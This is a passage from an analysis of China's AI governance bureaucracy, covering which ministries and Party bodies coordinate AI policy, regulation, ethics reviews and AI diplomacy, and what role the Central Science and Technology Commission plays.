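| NDRC | Coordinates AI policy between ministries and leads AI Plus, the programme to spread AI through the economy | Li Qiang, Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng |
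| MIIT | Handles industrial uses, and supports the CAC with standards and testing | Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier |
| The Ministry | Advises the leadership on science and funds major national projects | Ding, through the Commission |

The first three agencies can reach the top leadership without going through the Commission. The CAC, for example, is the office of a different Party commission, so its AI rules can have the Party's backing even if the science commission never discusses them.

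The NDRC's role is less formal. According to Sheehan, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed how far behind China was, but never announced this. It is unclear how the coordination works or how effective it is.

### The 2017 plan and AI Plus

The Ministry used to have a larger role. In 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Sheehan, the Ministry was probably the plan's lead author and certainly led its implementation. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that the Ministry set up advisory committees and steered money to basic research and practical applications. The CAC had only a marginal role in this.

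The State Council also issued AI Plus, in August 2025, but the NDRC leads it. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes a programme with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 that covers science, industry, consumption, governance and global cooperation. The science part calls for large AI models built for research, which is close to the Commission's own work.

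The 2023 reorganisation does not fully explain why the NDRC took over AI coordination from the Ministry, because the Ministry's planning of high-technology industry went to MIIT. Singer and Sheehan point to the economy instead. Growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022 and Chinese AI companies were behind, so in their account the leadership wanted an agency that would weigh control against development.

The two plans also have different aims. The earlier one relied heavily on research, so a science ministry was a natural choice to run it. AI Plus is meant to spread the technology through the economy, which suits an economic planner. It is therefore at most a minor setback for the Commission, which the Party created to direct research. But the Ministry has not regained the lead on AI, despite its new link to a Party commission.

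### Binding rules and the planned AI law

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures of July 2023. Seven agencies signed them, in this order: the CAC, the NDRC, the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Radio and Television Administration. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures is one measure of an agency's influence. The CAC's April draft would have required developers to ensure that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version was milder, with the NDRC as second signatory.

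The March 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content are a fairer test of the Commission's role than these rules, because these came out in the month of its first meeting. The CAC issued the labelling rules with MIIT, the public security ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The Ministry of Science and Technology did not sign them, but neither did the NDRC, so an agency can evidently have a coordinating role without signing every rule.

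The CAC also has practical experience that the Commission's office lacks. It makes companies register and test certain AI models before release, and companies filed 238 generative AI services with it in 2024, up from 64 the year before. For years the CAC was mainly concerned with censoring political content, but it increasingly deals with the dangers of advanced AI as well. Two organisations under it have published a framework that covers extreme risks such as loss of human control, and Sheehan reports that the framework now guides new technical standards.

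China has been slower to adopt a general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both included a draft, but economic problems took priority, according to *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025). Xi called for new AI laws at a Politburo study session in April 2025 (CSET, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*). On 3 November 2026, the NDRC said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, 2026).

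The NDRC is an economic planning agency, and making this statement fits its coordinating role, but the agency that announces a law doesn't necessarily draft it. The Commission could still discuss the law, since its duties include deliberating on major science policies.

### Ethics reviews

The Commission has a stronger claim to authority over AI ethics than over any other part of AI regulation, because the reform plan put the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission under its leadership. In CSET's translation, the relevant clause describes the ethics body as an "academic and professional expert committee", so that body advises rather than regulates. The clause covers science ethics in general and does not mention AI.

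The Ministry had already set up an expert committee in 2019 to develop an ethical framework for AI research. According to Sheehan, the principles its committees developed influenced later documents, including the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi introduced in 2023. The Ministry also led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews in sensitive fields, including AI. The general rules on these reviews were issued in September 2023 with the Commission's stated consent.

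However, MIIT took the lead when the government wrote specific rules for AI in 2025. The following spring, *清风物语* (2026), a Chinese Academy of Sciences newsletter, reprinted trial measures on AI ethics reviews for working scientists.

Of all the cases in AI policy, this one suggests most strongly that the Commission has little influence. The subject was within its remit and its own office had done the early work, but a different ministry, MIIT, took over. The Commission may still have had a role, for example by approving the AI rules without drafting them. There were also practical reasons to choose MIIT, which knows the companies that have to carry out the reviews.

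### Who represents China abroad

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, led China's delegation to the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Wu had been an AI scientist. The Ministry has not had such a prominent role in AI diplomacy since.

The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side at talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024. The Ministry of Science and Technology came second in the Chinese list of participants, ahead of the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission came last, which shows that a Party commission can attend such talks under its own name. The Central Science and Technology Commission was not listed, although the Ministry of Science and Technology serves as its office.

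The talks achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Later that year Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes that as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of June 2026.

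For the Paris summit in February 2025, China sent Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees MIIT. Sheehan suggests that this reflected the summit's different emphasis and China's greater interest in it. Chinese leaders thought their invitation to the UK summit had come at the last minute, but the Paris invitation came early and was for a leader. The choice of Zhang may therefore have had more to do with his rank than with any loss of confidence in the Ministry.

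China also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit. It is China's closest equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes, and parts of the bureaucracy had competed to control it. The association is not formally part of the government, but Sheehan reports that he and others heard it is under the NDRC. It brings together existing institutions, and it is unclear whether it has any power beyond theirs. Asia Society found that China still had no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

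In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. Two months later China was still deciding which ministries would take part (Quartz, 2026). The first session was held in September as part of trade talks in New York led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China's commerce ministry said the session came under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

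The results so far are modest:

- Later in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the next exchange was due by November.
- Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
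- A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.
- After the leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carried the remark.

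He Lifeng's role leading the talks reveals little about the Commission. He was already dealing with Bessent on trade, and for that reason Sheehan had named him as the logical counterpart before the talks began. If the Americans had put their science office in charge, China might well have chosen someone from the Ministry.

### Ding's statements on AI

Ding speaks about AI fairly often, but not as director of the Commission. Reports of the five occasions below all call Ding a vice premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, and none mentions the Commission.

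| Date | Audience | What Ding said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | World Economic Forum in Davos | China wants to balance development and security and will not engage in excessive international competition. The UN should have the central role in governing AI. |
| 29 April 2026 | Digital China Summit in Fuzhou | China's AI sector must be self-reliant enough to withstand outside pressure. AI must remain under human control. |
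| 9 July 2026 | Assemblies of the two national academies | Scientists should use AI to speed up discoveries. |
| 3 September 2026 | Eastern Economic Forum in Russia | Countries should develop AI, keep it safe, share its benefits and govern it together, with the UN in a key role. |
| 13 October 2026 | Advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school | AI should benefit all humanity. Board members are welcome to support the World AI Cooperation Organization. |

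At Davos, Ding compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver will not feel safe accelerating without working brakes, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). Ding also warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. Ding cited the UN's work on nuclear safety and biosecurity as a precedent for its leadership.

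The concern about safety recurs in 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026) reports that Ding called in Fuzhou for human control of AI, and Sputnik's *丁薛祥：確保人工智能始終能夠處於人類的掌控之中至關重要* (2026) reports that he did so again in Russia. His other messages depend more on the audience. He made the call to withstand outside pressure at a domestic event and the appeals to the UN at international ones.

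These statements are better evidence of the leadership's position than of the Commission's. Xi also called for human control of AI at the Shenzhen meeting. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), the organisation that Ding promoted in October was one Xi had presented in July as a major Chinese initiative. Premier Li Qiang also chaired a State Council study session on AI in February 2026.

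Ding's portfolio as vice premier also includes the NDRC, the agency that coordinates AI policy and runs AI Plus. This gives him a second way to influence AI, and he could use it to change AI Plus without involving the Commission.

But Ding shares this influence with others. Li is the premier, and He Lifeng used to run the NDRC, which his protégé Zheng Shanjie now heads. Sheehan thinks He Lifeng's connection to the agency is probably the most important of the three.

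### How active the Commission is in private

In September 2024 Goodrich found almost no public reference linking the Commission to AI, but judged that the Commission was "almost certainly playing a role behind closed doors". Sheehan called the Ministry's role in domestic AI regulation "largely indirect". The two views are compatible because Goodrich was discussing AI as a whole, not just regulation.

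Public references were still hard to find in 2025 and 2026. A search of local and ministry notices from those years for the Commission's short name, 中央科技委, together with 人工智能 (artificial intelligence), turned up none that credited it with a decision on AI. The documents that did turn up point to other authorities:

- Five agencies issued the *“人工智能+教育”行动计划* (2026), a plan for AI in education. The education ministry came first and the Ministry of Science and Technology fourth. The plan cites the State Council's AI Plus document as a basis.
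- The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) cites national plans and the city's own five-year plan. Chongqing's development and reform commission, the local counterpart of the NDRC, drew up a separate draft plan for AI Plus.
- The *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), a call for research proposals under the national AI "megaproject", came from the project's own office.
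- An article on China's AI milestones, Qianlong's *人工智能发展的中国之道* (2026), lists the 2017 plan and several five-year plans, and credits Xi's leadership.

Secrecy probably does not explain all of this. Ministries and cities have named the Commission when announcing research funds and innovation zones, so they would have little reason to hide its role in a plan for schools. The Commission is probably not much involved in spreading AI through the economy and public services. The search is much weaker evidence about secret work, such as military AI, and it could have missed a passing mention in a long document.

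If the Commission does shape AI policy, it most likely does so through the megaproject, since determining major research projects is one of its founding duties. The project's goals include world-leading AI, wider use of AI in the economy and national defence, and a fairly complete set of AI laws and ethical norms. Its first public call of 2026 had six two-year research tasks, including one to build AI agents that can generate scientific hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. However, the project shares its name and its aim of world leadership with the 2017 plan, so the Commission may have inherited the project.

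The Commission could also influence AI policy through the information it gives leaders. Goodrich says its office sends reports on scientific developments in China and abroad to the Commission's members and to ministries. These reports very likely cover AI. If so, they could affect how senior officials judge China's progress and the risks, even when another agency writes the rules.

Analysts disagree about how closely the Party directs AI policy. Johnson describes technology planning as increasingly centralised under the Party, drawing mainly on Politburo sessions, State Council plans and an MIIT meeting. Qiao-Franco and van Beek argue that neither Xi nor the Party seems to intervene directly in the details, which ministries work out with experts and companies. But their account is a poor guide to what the Commission does, because it has the ministries supervised by a State Council leading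 group that the 2023 reform abolished when it created the Commission.

Sheehan takes a position between these two, arguing that bodies above the ministries give political direction and approval but rarely deal with the details of regulation. He therefore recommends that American officials talk to the CAC about testing models and to the Ministry about where the science is heading. His account is also the most plausible one for the Commission. Goodrich is probably right that the Commission is active on AI, but mainly in choosing research and advising leaders.
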